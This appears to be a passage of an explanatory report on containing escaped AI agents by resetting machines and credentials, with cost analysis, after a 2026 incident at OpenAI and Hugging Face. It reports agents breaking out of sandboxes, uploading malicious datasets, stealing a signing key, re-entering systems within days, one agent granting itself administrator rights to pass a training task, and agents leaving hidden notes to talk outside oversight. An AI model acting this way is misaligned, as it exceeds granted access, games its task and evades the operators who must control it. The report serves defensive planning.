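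Software used for a rebuild can be unsafe even if nobody has planted anything in it. The Artifactory software that OpenAI reinstalled contained flaws its makers had introduced by accident, and agents used these much as they would have used planted ones. Hugging Face faced the more usual danger of tampered source code, because the agents had been able to write to its code. According to noze, the company's review found no unauthorised changes, and its published images and packages matched their expected fingerprints. Noze also says no outside investigator had confirmed the company's account when it appeared in July.

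Hugging Face's response is the better example to follow for credentials, because the company replaced more than just the credentials it knew the agents had taken. OpenAI's revocations on 5 July also seem to have worked, since agents needed a new flaw to become administrators again. The theft of the signing key ended this protection eight days later.

Both companies kept something that could bring the problem back. OpenAI kept its research model, with whatever behaviors it had learned in training. The agents had broken into Hugging Face by uploading malicious datasets, and the company could not discard every dataset because it stores them for its users. Instead, it fixed the code that read them, so any malicious datasets of this kind that remained were harmless to its workers. Fixing the code is often more practical than checking all the data.

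The rebuild at OpenAI is strong evidence against relying on the fifth premise, though it is a single case. The operator had removed the known footholds and repaired the known flaw, yet thousands of new attempts began within two days. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which probably shortened the re-entry time considerably.

Hugging Face has reported no return by the agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential replacement and immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked. Both measures very likely helped, but the rebuilt systems faced at most six days of attempts, from a much smaller group than the hundreds of agents that broke in on 11 July. Many agents had stopped on 12 July, the rest lost their outside base on 13 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests on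 19 July. It is therefore unclear how the rebuilt systems would have fared against the full group.

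## What resets cost in capability and productivity

OpenAI's first rebuild in July 2026 disrupted work only briefly, with a new package server running within six hours. The second response disrupted work far more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" until the vulnerabilities had patches.

### What OpenAI stopped

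OpenAI first paused every run in its research clusters in which one of its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research", and safety work had priority in moving to the new systems.

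Some restrictions are meant to last. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that high-risk jobs can no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another machine. They can use only a service that stores copies of the internet content they need. Other research jobs need individual approval before they can fetch anything live.

OpenAI has not published a total cost. It estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at between $4 million and $15 million. Neither figure measures the cost of a reset. The incident was also only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking, and it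 told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

Most of the burden OpenAI describes came from stopping, isolating and monitoring work, and only a small part came from replacing machines. The episode is therefore weak evidence that resets are burdensome. It is better evidence that an easy reset can be a poor choice, since agents were back on the internet within two days of the first one.

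### Start-up time and extra machines

A machine does no useful work while it restarts, so the share of time lost is the start-up time divided by the reset interval. Polinsky and colleagues report that restoring a web server from its image took over 20 seconds on their test cloud in 2019, and that Firecracker, Amazon's software for running very small virtual machines, could start one in 125 milliseconds. An agent's machine may also have to install packages and download code, so the table also includes a hypothetical start-up time of five minutes.

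| Start-up time | Time lost with a reset every 12 hours | Time lost with a reset every hour | Time lost with a reset every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 milliseconds | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 20 seconds | 0.05% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 5 minutes | 0.7% | 8% | Never ready |

Start-up time hardly matters if the operator resets servers every several hours, but it matters a great deal if the operator resets a server after every request. A site that receives ten requests a second would have about 200 servers restarting at any moment if each took 20 seconds to restart, but only one or two if each took 125 milliseconds.

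Polinsky and colleagues tested a design that sends each request to several servers and compares what they write. One version cut throughput by 65% compared with a single ordinary server, mostly because of this duplication and comparison rather than the resets. With two kinds of server, 25 of each, and resets off, the system already handled about 55% fewer requests. Resetting once for every two requests made no difference to throughput, while resetting once per request brought the loss to 65%. The average response time also rose from about 0.52 to 0.96 seconds.

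The design also needed more hardware. The two-kind version used 233% more virtual processors than the ordinary server, and a four-kind version used 300% more. Compared with the ordinary server, each processor handled about a tenth as many requests in the two-kind version and about a twenty-fourth as many in the four-kind version. These results make the resets look somewhat less disruptive than they were, because the researchers simulated each one as a one-second absence instead of the 20 seconds it really took.

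### The work of making a system rebuildable

Before a company can replace its servers routinely, it has to record every setting that staff have changed by hand, automate the server build, move the data onto separate storage and check that the new machines behave like the old ones. The amount of work depends mostly on how much of this the company has already done. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by a research group at Google Cloud, about 24% of respondents said that a finished change to their software reached users within a day, while about 15% said it took more than a month. The slower teams probably have the most left to automate.

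There is a good argument that this work saves at least as much effort as it takes, because the pipeline that replaces a suspicious server also delivers updates and can restore the previous version if an update fails. In the survey's foreword, the researcher Gene Kim recalls that companies once released software only about once a year because each release took hundreds of risky manual steps. By 2015, Amazon was making 136,000 releases a day. DORA calls the supposed trade-off between speed and stability "a myth" because nearly 40% of its sample belonged to groups of teams that did well on both.

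The survey does not test resets, however. Its measure of stability covers releases that go wrong by accident, and well-run teams may be both fast and stable for reasons unrelated to automated rebuilding. DORA also found that AI use was associated with faster delivery but also with more failed releases and unplanned repairs. A team in that position has more use for quick replacement, but it is also rebuilding from code it has checked less well.

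Systems that depend closely on one another are the hardest to convert. Kim describes a trial at Adidas in which teams with largely independent systems became 20% to 30% more productive with AI, while teams tied to the company's central planning software gained little or nothing. The same independence also lets an operator replace one server without stopping the others. Payroll systems often lack it, because accounting, tax and personnel software all connect to them.

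### Certificates that expire before anyone renews them

Short-lived credentials cause an outage whenever renewal fails. The best example is the certificate that lets a browser check that it has reached the genuine website. When a certificate expires, browsers warn visitors away and many programs refuse to connect. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree the rules for public certificates, has voted to make them expire much sooner. As Wilson (2025) set out in *Voting Period Begins*, the maximum lifetime falls from 398 days to 47. UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) gives the steps:

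- 200 days from 15 March 2026
- 100 days from 15 March 2027
- 47 days from 15 March 2029

Hicks reports in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that the first step took effect on time. Some organisations will face shorter limits before the schedule requires them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, for example, expects its supplier to impose a 90-day limit at the end of 2026. The Forum is also cutting how long an issuer can rely on an earlier check that the customer controls the web address, from 398 days to ten. Hicks points out that customers will then have to prove control for nearly every certificate.

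Akamai, which sells services for websites, says the work increases about ninefold and warns that tracking renewals by hand will lead to outages. The ninefold figure is about right, since a company with 500 certificates makes about 460 renewals a year when each certificate lasts 398 days and about 3,900 when each lasts 47 days. If its staff miss one renewal in a thousand, outages rise from about one every two years to about four a year.

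By 2029, anyone who runs more than a few public websites will have to automate the renewal of their 47-day certificates, whether or not they worry about AI agents. This weakens the objection that short-lived credentials are too much trouble, because companies will already have bought or built much of the automation they need. The shorter lifetime does little to stop agents directly, because a stolen key may still work for weeks and an agent can do its damage in minutes.

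The shorter a credential's lifetime, the less time staff have to repair a broken renewal service. If a program renews halfway through, a 47-day certificate leaves them more than three weeks, and a one-hour token leaves them 30 minutes. When the tokens expire, every program that depends on the service stops at about the same time. Operators who choose very short lifetimes need more than one issuing service and an alarm that sounds at the first failed renewal. An outage can also discourage operators from replacing credentials, as it did at Microsoft, which stopped replacing its signing keys after one.

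### Passwords that people choose and keys that machines make

The best-known evidence against scheduled changes concerns passwords. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) say that services must not require periodic password changes but must force a change when there is evidence of compromise. An earlier edition only advised against periodic changes. *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, a set of answers to common questions about that edition, explains that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon. When they do change them, they often make a small edit, such as raising a number by one, so anyone who knows the old password can guess the new one.

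This is a good reason not to make staff change their passwords every month as a defence against agents, but it probably doesn't apply to machine credentials. NIST's rule covers secrets that a person is meant to choose and to memorise or write down, and its reasoning depends on how people behave. Software generates each new key at random, so the new key is as strong as the old one and can't be guessed from it. The same guidelines also limit how long people can stay signed in before proving who they are again, to at most 12 hours at the highest level of assurance, so NIST has no general objection to credentials that expire.

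Where staff handle machine keys by hand, frequent replacement is worthwhile only after the work is automated. An engineer who has to paste a new key into 20 programs every month has a strong incentive to give it a two-year lifetime instead, or to leave a copy in a shared document to save time.

Waiting for evidence of compromise is also riskier with an employed agent than with a customer's password, because the evidence may never appear.

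### Waiting for permission

If an agent's access ends with each task, the agent has to request access again for the next one. If a person approves the requests, the delay depends on that person's working hours. Suppose an agent requests a salary table at six in the evening, the approver returns at nine the next morning, and the operator resets agents every 12 hours. The reset comes before the answer, and the agent then has to work out why it requested the table in the previous session.

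Automatic approval is faster. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review actions that need extra permissions and either block them or ask the user. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it examined. A reviewing model can be wrong, so an operator might let it decide routine requests and have a person decide those that involve signing keys or administrator rights.

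Taking away access can also make agents behave worse. OpenAI found that during training, its models were particularly likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post that showed a certain time, using a practice website with no way to set it. The agent searched its environment and discovered that its browser was running with full administrator rights. It gave itself the same rights and used them to change the time, and the training rewarded it for succeeding.

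A reset that brings an agent back without a tool it needs could therefore provoke the behaviour the reset was meant to contain. The operator should test each new machine before giving it to the agent, and the agent needs an acceptable way to report that it is stuck. OpenAI now wants its training to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Evidence that disappears with the machine

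Keeping a copy of each discarded disk saves evidence that a reset would destroy, but frequent resets make this expensive. A server with a 100-gigabyte disk and hourly resets would produce 72 terabytes of copies in 30 days. If only 1% of the disk differs from the original image each time, storing only the differences would take less than one terabyte.

Keeping a random sample of disks is cheaper still. Suppose a server is reset every hour and an agent replants its foothold before each reset. If the operator keeps one disk in 20, there is about a 71% chance that at least one disk kept from a given day contains the foothold (1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71). A sample will usually miss a foothold that was present at only one reset. Disk copies also omit programs that existed only in memory. They may contain passwords and keys, so the archive needs as much protection from agents as the servers do.

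Analyzing saved evidence can still be expensive. OpenAI had plenty of it, and the experts Forlini cites put the computing cost of the investigation in the millions.

### An 11-day proof with a reset every 12 hours

Losing memory is the biggest setback from a reset for agents that work on one task for days. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days in 2026 to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Resets every 12 hours would have interrupted that work 21 times, and each time the operator would have had to decide what to give the next session.

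| What the next session receives | What the work loses | Where a plant could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything, so the proof never gets finished | Nowhere in the team's files |
| Only the steps that a separate program has checked | Unfinished steps and the lessons of failed attempts | In the proof files, unless the operator exports them in an inert form |
| Checked steps and a list of open ones in a fixed format | Most of the reasoning behind the plan | As above, with a little room in the list |
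| All files and notes | Very little | In any note or file |

Even a good handover takes time, because the new session has to read to catch up on the earlier work. If this reading takes c hours and resets come every T hours, only T − c hours of each later session are useful. With one hour of reading, the proof would have taken about 287 hours, or nearly 12 days. With resets every two hours, it would have taken about twice as long. The reading takes far longer than the 20 seconds a machine might need to start.

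Resetting at random times loses even more work. With intervals of six to 12 hours, there would be about 28 resets in 11 days. If the agents saved their progress once an hour, each reset would destroy half an hour of work on average, or about 14 hours in total. The operator can avoid most of this loss by having its own software save the work continuously, without telling the agents when the next reset is due.

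Whatever lets a 13-hour proof survive a 12-hour reset can also let a 13-hour attack survive it. The operator therefore has to find things to carry over that help the legitimate task but not the attack. Proof steps are ideal because a separate program can check them. Notes are less suitable because they are just text, which can hold an attack plan as easily as a proof plan. Keeping all the notes is no worse than leaving the agents running, but it loses much of the benefit of the reset.

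Ordinary software is harder to check than a proof because tests can accept code that contains a planted vulnerability. Someone would therefore have to review what each session passes to the next. At two hours per review, 21 handovers would take a person 42 hours. For a task that needs no outside access, it makes more sense to isolate the agents for the whole 11 days, with no network or valuable credentials, and examine the result once at the end. Resets are more useful when the agents have to work on live systems during the task.

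Operators also have the most reason to worry about long tasks. In the July tests, the longer OpenAI let a model work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. Task difficulty probably explains part of this, since 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the board were among the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A limit on time without progress would have stopped many of those agents and lost few correct answers. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem could have continued under such a limit as long as they kept producing steps that passed the check.

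Erasing all of an agent's memory every 12 hours may also give it more reason to hide a copy of its notes where the operator does not look. OpenAI traced much of the unauthorised communication in its training runs to agents that left notes in shared systems, often as external memory. Other agents found the notes and realised that they could reply. An approved notebook with a strict format, which the operator can read and clear, reduces the incentive to hide notes.

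### Resetting by risk

The costs differ so much between systems that one schedule for everything is wasteful. A simple calculation shows why. Let R be the cost of one reset, D the harm an agent does in each hour of control, and m its average re-entry time. When the reset interval T is much shorter than m, the agent has control for about T/(2m) of the time, so the total cost per hour is roughly

R/T + D × T/(2m).

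The first term falls as resets become rarer and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2mR/D).

The table applies this to three systems, with invented figures.

| System | Cost of a reset | Harm per hour of control | Average re-entry time | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable worker that runs an agent's code | $0.05 | $10 | 48 hours | About 40 minutes |
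| Shared package server | $500 | $100 | 48 hours | About a day |
| Signing key | $50,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 hours | About two weeks |

Resetting all three every 40 minutes would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, nearly all of it for the signing key, while resetting them every two weeks would leave an agent in control of the worker about 85% of the time. Automation helps but does not make constant resets sensible, because the best reset frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per reset. Cutting that cost to a quarter justifies resetting only twice as often.

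Disposable worker machines are the easiest to reset. The operator can replace them after every task instead of on a fixed schedule, which interrupts no work and loses nothing worth keeping, because the finished results have already left the machine. Source code has no useful reset interval, because returning to an old version discards months of legitimate work along with anything an agent planted, so it needs review instead.

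Shared services are the weak point of this approach. They are reset less often because interrupting them disrupts a lot of work, but they are also agents' main targets. OpenAI's package server was one such service. A weekly reset would have replaced it seven hours before agents stole its signing key, but five days after they regained internet access.

The calculation also assumes that harm builds up steadily, which is wrong for a signing key that an agent can copy in seconds. Replacing the key every two weeks limits how long a stolen copy works but does not prevent the theft. For systems that hold such keys, money is usually better spent on keeping agents out than on more frequent resets. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after July, when it removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges. A company that cannot do without a shared server can still make it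 read-only for agents and give each group of agents its own copy, so that replacing one disrupts fewer people.
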